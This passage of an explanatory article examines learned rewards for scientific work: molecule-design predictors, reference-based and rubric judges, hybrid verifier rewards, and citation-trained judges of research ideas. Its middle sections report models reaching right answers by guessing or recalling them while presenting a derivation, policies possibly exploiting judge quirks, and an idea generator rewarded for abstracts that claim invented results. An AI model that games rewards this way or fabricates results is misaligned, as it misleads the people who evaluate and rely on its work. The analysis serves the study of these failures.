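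The thresholds are difficult to choose because ones that are too loose exclude nothing, while ones that are too strict may leave no overlap between the domains, so no molecule can earn a reward. DyRAMO tries a set of thresholds, runs the generator, and scores the outcome by the strictness of the thresholds and the average reward of the best tenth of the molecules. A search method called Bayesian optimisation then uses the earlier scores to choose the next set. Each search tried only 40 of the 512,000 possible combinations (80 options for each of three properties).

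Yoshizawa and colleagues tested DyRAMO on inhibitors of EGFR, a target of cancer drugs. The molecules also had to resist breakdown in the body and pass through membranes. The selected thresholds were 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The resulting molecules had high predicted activity and contained quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors. Without the thresholds, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known inhibitors and were far from the training data.

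In another test, the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still designed one of them, gefitinib. This is encouraging because gefitinib works in patients, but it is weaker evidence than a new drug would be. The generator was trained on 224,153 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and these might have included gefitinib or close relatives. One known success also isn't enough to estimate how many of the other designs would fail.

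Even a molecule close to the training data can get a badly wrong prediction, because at an activity cliff a small change in structure causes a large change in activity. Similarity limits also become harder to satisfy as the number of properties grows. When Yoshizawa and colleagues used 13 properties, they offered only thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and most of the selected ones were low.

### Testing a few candidates and retraining

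DyRAMO avoids the region where its predictors are unreliable, but that region may contain good molecules. Yoshizawa and colleagues expect new measurements to extend the reliable region, though at a cost. They also suggest using physical simulations for unfamiliar molecules, and point out that experiments have confirmed some designs based on quantum chemistry. But simulations can't yet cover every property a drug needs.

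Developers can add measurements in a loop:

1. The generator proposes many molecules, and the predictor scores them.
2. Chemists make and test a small number, most of them with high scores.
3. The developers retrain the predictor on the old and new measurements.
4. The generator searches again with the new predictor as its reward.

Suppose that 1% of the proposed molecules are active, and that the predictor accepts half of the active ones and 2% of the inactive ones. By the acceptance formula from best-of-N sampling, about 20% of the accepted molecules are active, so if chemists test 100 of them, about 80 will fail. These failures are useful for retraining because they are molecules that the predictor overrates. If retraining on them halves the false-positive rate, about 34 of the next 100 accepted molecules will be active.

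Chemists should use some of their tests on molecules that the predictor rejects. In this example it misses half of the active ones, and testing only high scorers would never reveal that. Each round also changes what the generator proposes, so the new predictor can develop new weaknesses, which the chemists have to find with their next measurements.

The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that turn out to be active, is the most direct measure of whether a predictor is useful. It needs a baseline, such as the hit rate for randomly chosen molecules in the same test. When active molecules are rare, a fair comparison may need thousands of tests. If 1% are active, for example, a random sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time.

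Without a baseline, a claimed improvement is hard to interpret. Molecule.one, a company that uses machine learning in chemical synthesis, lists a 2025 presentation titled "10× Higher Hit Rates At 3–10× Lower Cost". A tenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%, and the title doesn't specify whether the comparison is with random choice, an older predictor or experienced chemists. A June 2026 item on the company's media page reports that a nearly autonomous AI chemist improved a difficult reaction in medicinal chemistry. We can't calculate a hit rate from that one success without knowing how many other proposals the system tested.

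## Can a learned reward judge open-ended scientific answers and research ideas?

A chemist can test a predicted molecule in a laboratory, but no instrument measures whether an explanation is sound or a research idea is worth pursuing. Training a model on such tasks means relying on another model's judgement, and the reliability of that judgement depends on the information the judge is given. A judge with an expert's reference answer only has to compare two answers, and a judge with a rubric only has to check a list of criteria. A new research idea has no reference answer or rubric, so the judge has to learn from how scientists received earlier ideas.

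### Comparing an answer with a reference

Su and colleagues point out that judging an answer without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in it. With a reference, large judge models agree closely, at least when the answers are short.

The researchers used such a judge to train a policy on ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and chemistry. The questions were originally multiple choice. The researchers removed the wrong options, so the policy had to write its own answer. The judge replies with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the reward is

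P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)),

where P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the two replies. If P(1) is 0.6 and P(0) is 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training and 23.1% after supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, after reinforcement learning with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

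| Source of the reward | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that require an exact match | 24.2 | 22.6 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, verdict only | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, probability | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge, verdict only | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter judge, probability | 31.2 | 30.3 |

The small judge was trained on 160,000 of the large judge's verdicts on answers that a policy had written during an earlier training run. Without this training, a judge of the same size left the policy at 10.9% with REINFORCE, below its starting point. Su and colleagues explain that small models often give right answers a low probability even when their verdict is correct. With GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, the same judge without this training brought the policy to 27.1%. The judge probably ranked answers well enough,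 but its scores were on a scale that didn't work with REINFORCE.

As the number of training questions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with rule-based rewards fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with the trained judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the small judge also graded the test answers, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would get inflated test scores. The model's verdicts agreed strongly with people's on 500 randomly chosen answers, but such a check can miss exploits that appear only under optimisation. The benefit also seems smaller on other benchmarks. With the RLOO algorithm, the trained judge beat the rules by 3.7 points on ExamQA, 1.0 point on five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on three general ones.

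Su and colleagues also haven't tested the method on truly open-ended answers. The ExamQA reference answers are about four words long, and the longest answers on which they checked agreement between judges had 30 to 50 words. They leave longer references, such as olympiad proofs, to future work.

### Keeping a reward model within a verifier's verdict

A reward model can score an answer without a reference, but it accepts many more wrong answers than a rule does. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to match automatically. The best rule accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

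Their method, HERO, lets the rule decide which answers are right and uses the reward model only to rank answers with the same verdict. Let s be an answer's position between the lowest score (0) and the highest (1) among the answers with its verdict. The reward is

−α + 2α·s if the rule rejects the answer,

1 − β + 2β·s if the rule accepts it.

If α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. So a rejected answer can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, however much the reward model overrates it. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

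The policy can now learn from a group in which the rule rejected every answer, whereas ordinary GRPO learns nothing from it. But the bound gives no protection in such a group because there is no accepted answer, so the reward model's scores alone determine which answers the policy learns to imitate. Standard GRPO would also divide the tiny differences in reward by their standard deviation, turning them into full-sized advantages.

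Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems at a time. GPT-4o graded the tests whose answers are hard to check. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training problems and tests | Reward model | Rules | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, tested on easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check, tested on hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check, tested on easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
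| Hard to check, tested on hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every row, but its advantage on hard-to-check tests shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3 when the training problems were also hard to check. Tao and colleagues explain that the rule then rejects nearly everything, so training has less reliable information. Open-ended science is closer to this case, and they experimented only in mathematics.

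Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. On one hard-to-check test, accuracy was 62.2% with no ranking, 65.2% with only the accepted answers ranked, 68.4% with only the rejected answers ranked, and 73.2% with both ranked. This fits the idea that some rejected answers are right or nearly right, and that the reward model can distinguish them from the rest.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

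Many good answers have no short reference that a judge could match. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the judgement into smaller ones. For each question, a language model reads an expert's reference answer and writes a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, every criterion belongs to one of four categories:

- Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which an answer is invalid.
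- Important criteria cover reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover style and extra depth.
- Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

Suppose the question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A rubric might give 5 points for saying that air pressure falls with height (Essential), 3 for saying that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure (Important), and 1 for being brief (Optional). It might deduct 4 points for blaming the cold mountain air (Pitfall).

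With the usual weighted score, a brief answer that mentions the fall in air pressure with height but not vapour pressure earns (5 + 1)/9, or 0.67. A brief answer that explains vapour pressure but omits the fall in air pressure earns (3 + 1)/9, or 0.44. The second answer is invalid by the definition of an Essential criterion, yet it gets almost half the maximum reward. GRPO would reinforce this answer in a group where no answer meets the Essential criterion.

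A stricter program could give no reward to any answer that misses an Essential criterion. The policy would then learn nothing from a difficult question until one of its answers happened to meet that criterion. A developer could also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. The judge could then consider how the criteria interact, but it would be harder to tell why an answer got its mark.

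Gunjal and colleagues report that training with the best version of their rubric rewards scored up to 28% higher on HealthBench-1k, a set of medical questions, than training in which a judge simply rated each answer on a scale. The 28% is a relative gain, such as a rise from 0.25 to 0.32, and comes from the most favourable comparison. Rubrics also matched or beat rewards based on expert-written reference answers, and they helped smaller judge models agree with human preferences.

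The comparison with reference answers doesn't show that rubrics can replace experts, because the model sees the expert's answer when it writes the rubric. The model is instructed to use that answer only as guidance, since it may be incomplete. The rubric can therefore credit good answers that differ from the expert's, but the model can also add criteria that no expert would choose.

### Right answers without the science

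A judge that compares only final answers rewards a right answer however the model reached it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often models take shortcuts on science benchmarks. They call it solution hacking when a model gets the right final answer but replaces an essential part of the reasoning with a guess, a search or a remembered result.

One chemistry problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. A model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fits, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Testing candidates would have been legitimate if the model had ruled out the alternatives. Guessed answers of this kind made up 60% of the shortcuts in chemistry, and guessed formulas made up 66% of those in physics. For example, a model that was supposed to derive the shape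 of a hanging elastic rope recalled that it is a parabola and added a two-line justification.

To measure shortcuts on a larger scale, Ren and colleagues built a detector from three language models that vote on each solution, with no model judging its own work. They compared its results with labels for 300 solutions, each labeled by one PhD expert. The detector flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions.

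The table covers the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems together, for six of the eleven models tested. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
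| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Shortcuts change the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5.5 gave the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini gave more without a shortcut.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. But with these error rates, the detector would overcount in any set of solutions where fewer than about 30% were shortcuts, because it would wrongly flag more clean solutions than it missed shortcuts. The false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the detector flagged almost nothing, and correcting for how the researchers chose the 300 solutions raised the estimates from an earlier detector. The rates could still be too high for the models that take few shortcuts.

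Some of the verdicts are also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the size of the primes from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers, and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because a search replaced the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes together proves that the answer is correct.

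In another experiment, the researchers told three models to derive their answers properly and to say so if they couldn't. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were right and took no shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost score had come from shortcuts. That share should have risen if the models could have properly solved the problems where they had taken shortcuts. On competition problems in mathematics and chemistry, it did rise under some of the instructions, which suggests that models sometimes take a shortcut on a problem they could have solved.

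Ren and colleagues suggest that RLVR may encourage shortcuts. Rewarding only the final answer favours guessing over giving up, and gives a correct guess the same reward as a derived answer. They present this as a conjecture, and none of their experiments changed how a model was trained. When they compared successive versions of the same models, shortcuts became rarer from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1. In the Claude Opus family, the rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next. Without knowing how each version was trained, we can't tell whether RLVR contributed to these trends. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the final answer alone and the other for its method as well.

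Rewarding the method requires judging it against the reasoning the problem is meant to test. Checking each step for mistakes isn't enough, because a solution that guesses the answer and then correctly verifies it may contain none. When Ren and colleagues used a step-by-step error checker to find shortcuts among solutions with right answers, only about 42% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 53% of the solutions without shortcuts for minor slips. A rubric can specify the derivation that an answer must contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which rubrics penalise spurious reasoning in mathematics that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

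### Learning which papers scientists cite

Nobody can write an answer key for the best next research idea, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use citations instead. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and a paper's impact as its expected total citations over all future years.

They started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and formed 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, but one has at least eight more citations, and the difference is at least 30% of the larger count. About 83% of the pairs come from physics.

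A language model called Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO trains the model against the actual citation counts, so this stage is RLVR with a very accurate verifier. It is uncertain whether predicting which paper has more citations is the right task for training a judge of research.

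The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after this training.

| What decides which paper is better | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
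| Attention online | 78.1 | 86.3 |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. Each model saw every pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and had to be right both times to get credit. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the paper shown first would score zero. This scoring method makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that rise must have come from learning to ignore the order.

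The tests are also easier than most real choices. In the first test, the better paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The conference pairs came from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions. A funding committee usually has to choose between proposals much closer in quality.

### Do citations measure quality or attention?

A paper can attract citations because it is good, because its topic is fashionable, or because its authors are famous. Tong and colleagues tried to separate these causes. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and appeared in the same subfield within the same three months. In another 245 pairs, the two papers had very similar topics. On these pairs, training still raised the accuracy of both sizes of Qwen3 by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The judge's input never includes the authors' names,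 so fame could have raised its accuracy only indirectly.

Fashion is harder to rule out, because two papers on the same broad topic can still differ in how well they match the field's current interests. They can also differ in how many researchers can use their methods, so a paper that introduces a widely used tool may collect more citations than one that answers a deeper question. A funder may care about these differences, but they aren't the same as scientific quality.

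The judge's transfer to other measures is mixed evidence that it learned to recognise quality. Peer reviewers read the papers, so agreement with their scores suggests that the judge learned something about quality, at least when the difference is large. But the judge also improved at predicting which papers attract more attention in news, blogs and social media. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that its judgement generalises, though they also say that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality. We would expect the same result from a judge that had learned to predict attention.

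Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge trained on early counts would learn to rate such papers low. The 2025 test is especially prone to this problem because it used counts from July 2026, when the newest papers were only months old.

### Training a model to propose ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up study in the same form. Its reward comes from a tournament judged by a 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge:

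1. The policy writes eight proposals for the same paper.
2. The judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons.
3. Each proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. A proposal that wins five earns 0.71.
4. GRPO makes proposals like the winners more likely.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The policy can therefore learn from nearly every group, even on a hard topic. But the average reward can't show whether the ideas are improving, and training still reinforces the winner in a group of eight poor ideas.

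Tong and colleagues trained two policies on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then chose by majority vote between the trained and untrained policies' ideas for 200 other papers. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of these comparisons, and the 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. The results were similar on papers published after the training period. Training also raised the larger policy's average win rate against ideas written by the three judge models from 30.3% to 54.2%, although the policy still lost to Gemini more often than it won.

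Most of this improvement didn't require training on citations. When an ordinary Qwen model replaced Scientific Judge in the tournament, the larger policy still won 73.0% of comparisons with its untrained version. Training the judge on 720,341 pairs of papers therefore added 8.5 percentage points to the win rate, or 12.5 on the later papers.

### Is the approval independent?

The three final judges had no part in training, which rules out some exploits. A proposal that succeeded only because of a quirk in the small training judge would probably not have succeeded with three larger models from other developers. But the final judges were given the same prompt as the training judge, which was to predict which paper would have more citations, so their approval can't be used to answer the objection that citations are the wrong target.

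In one example, the untrained policy proposed changing a model before reinforcement learning, and the trained policy proposed adding a bonus to the reward. All three judges preferred the bonus. GLM-5 explained that researchers adopt and cite small changes to a reward more quickly, and Gemini described the winning idea as "better-branded". These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they are little help in judging whether the method would work.

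Judges that read only a title and an abstract also can't check what the abstract claims. Scientific Judge learned from abstracts of real papers, which usually described work that had been done. The policy is told to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and its proposals report results from experiments that nobody has run. The winning proposal in this example claims gains in mathematics, programming and science. The untrained policy invents results too, but only the trained one was rewarded for making its abstract more attractive. If impressive claims help real papers gain citations, inventing stronger ones is an easy way to win the tournament. Tong and colleagues did not test whether the policy learned to do this.

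The majority vote was 84.4% accurate at predicting citations for real papers. This doesn't show how accurate it is on proposals optimised to win the vote; the mathematics verifiers that failed in training had also done well on fixed answers. Chemists who use a predictor to guide molecule design have the same problem, but they can make a few of the molecules and measure them.

Human experts could provide better evidence by comparing proposals without knowing which model wrote them, though they too can mistake a persuasive abstract for a good idea. According to Tong and colleagues, human evaluations have found that language models can generate novel ideas but often can't tell promising ideas from those that are only superficially new. The most direct test is to carry out the research, which Tong and colleagues suggest doing for some of the ideas. But this would take a lot of work. If 20% of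 the untrained policy's ideas and 30% of the trained policy's succeeded, researchers would need to test nearly 300 ideas from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
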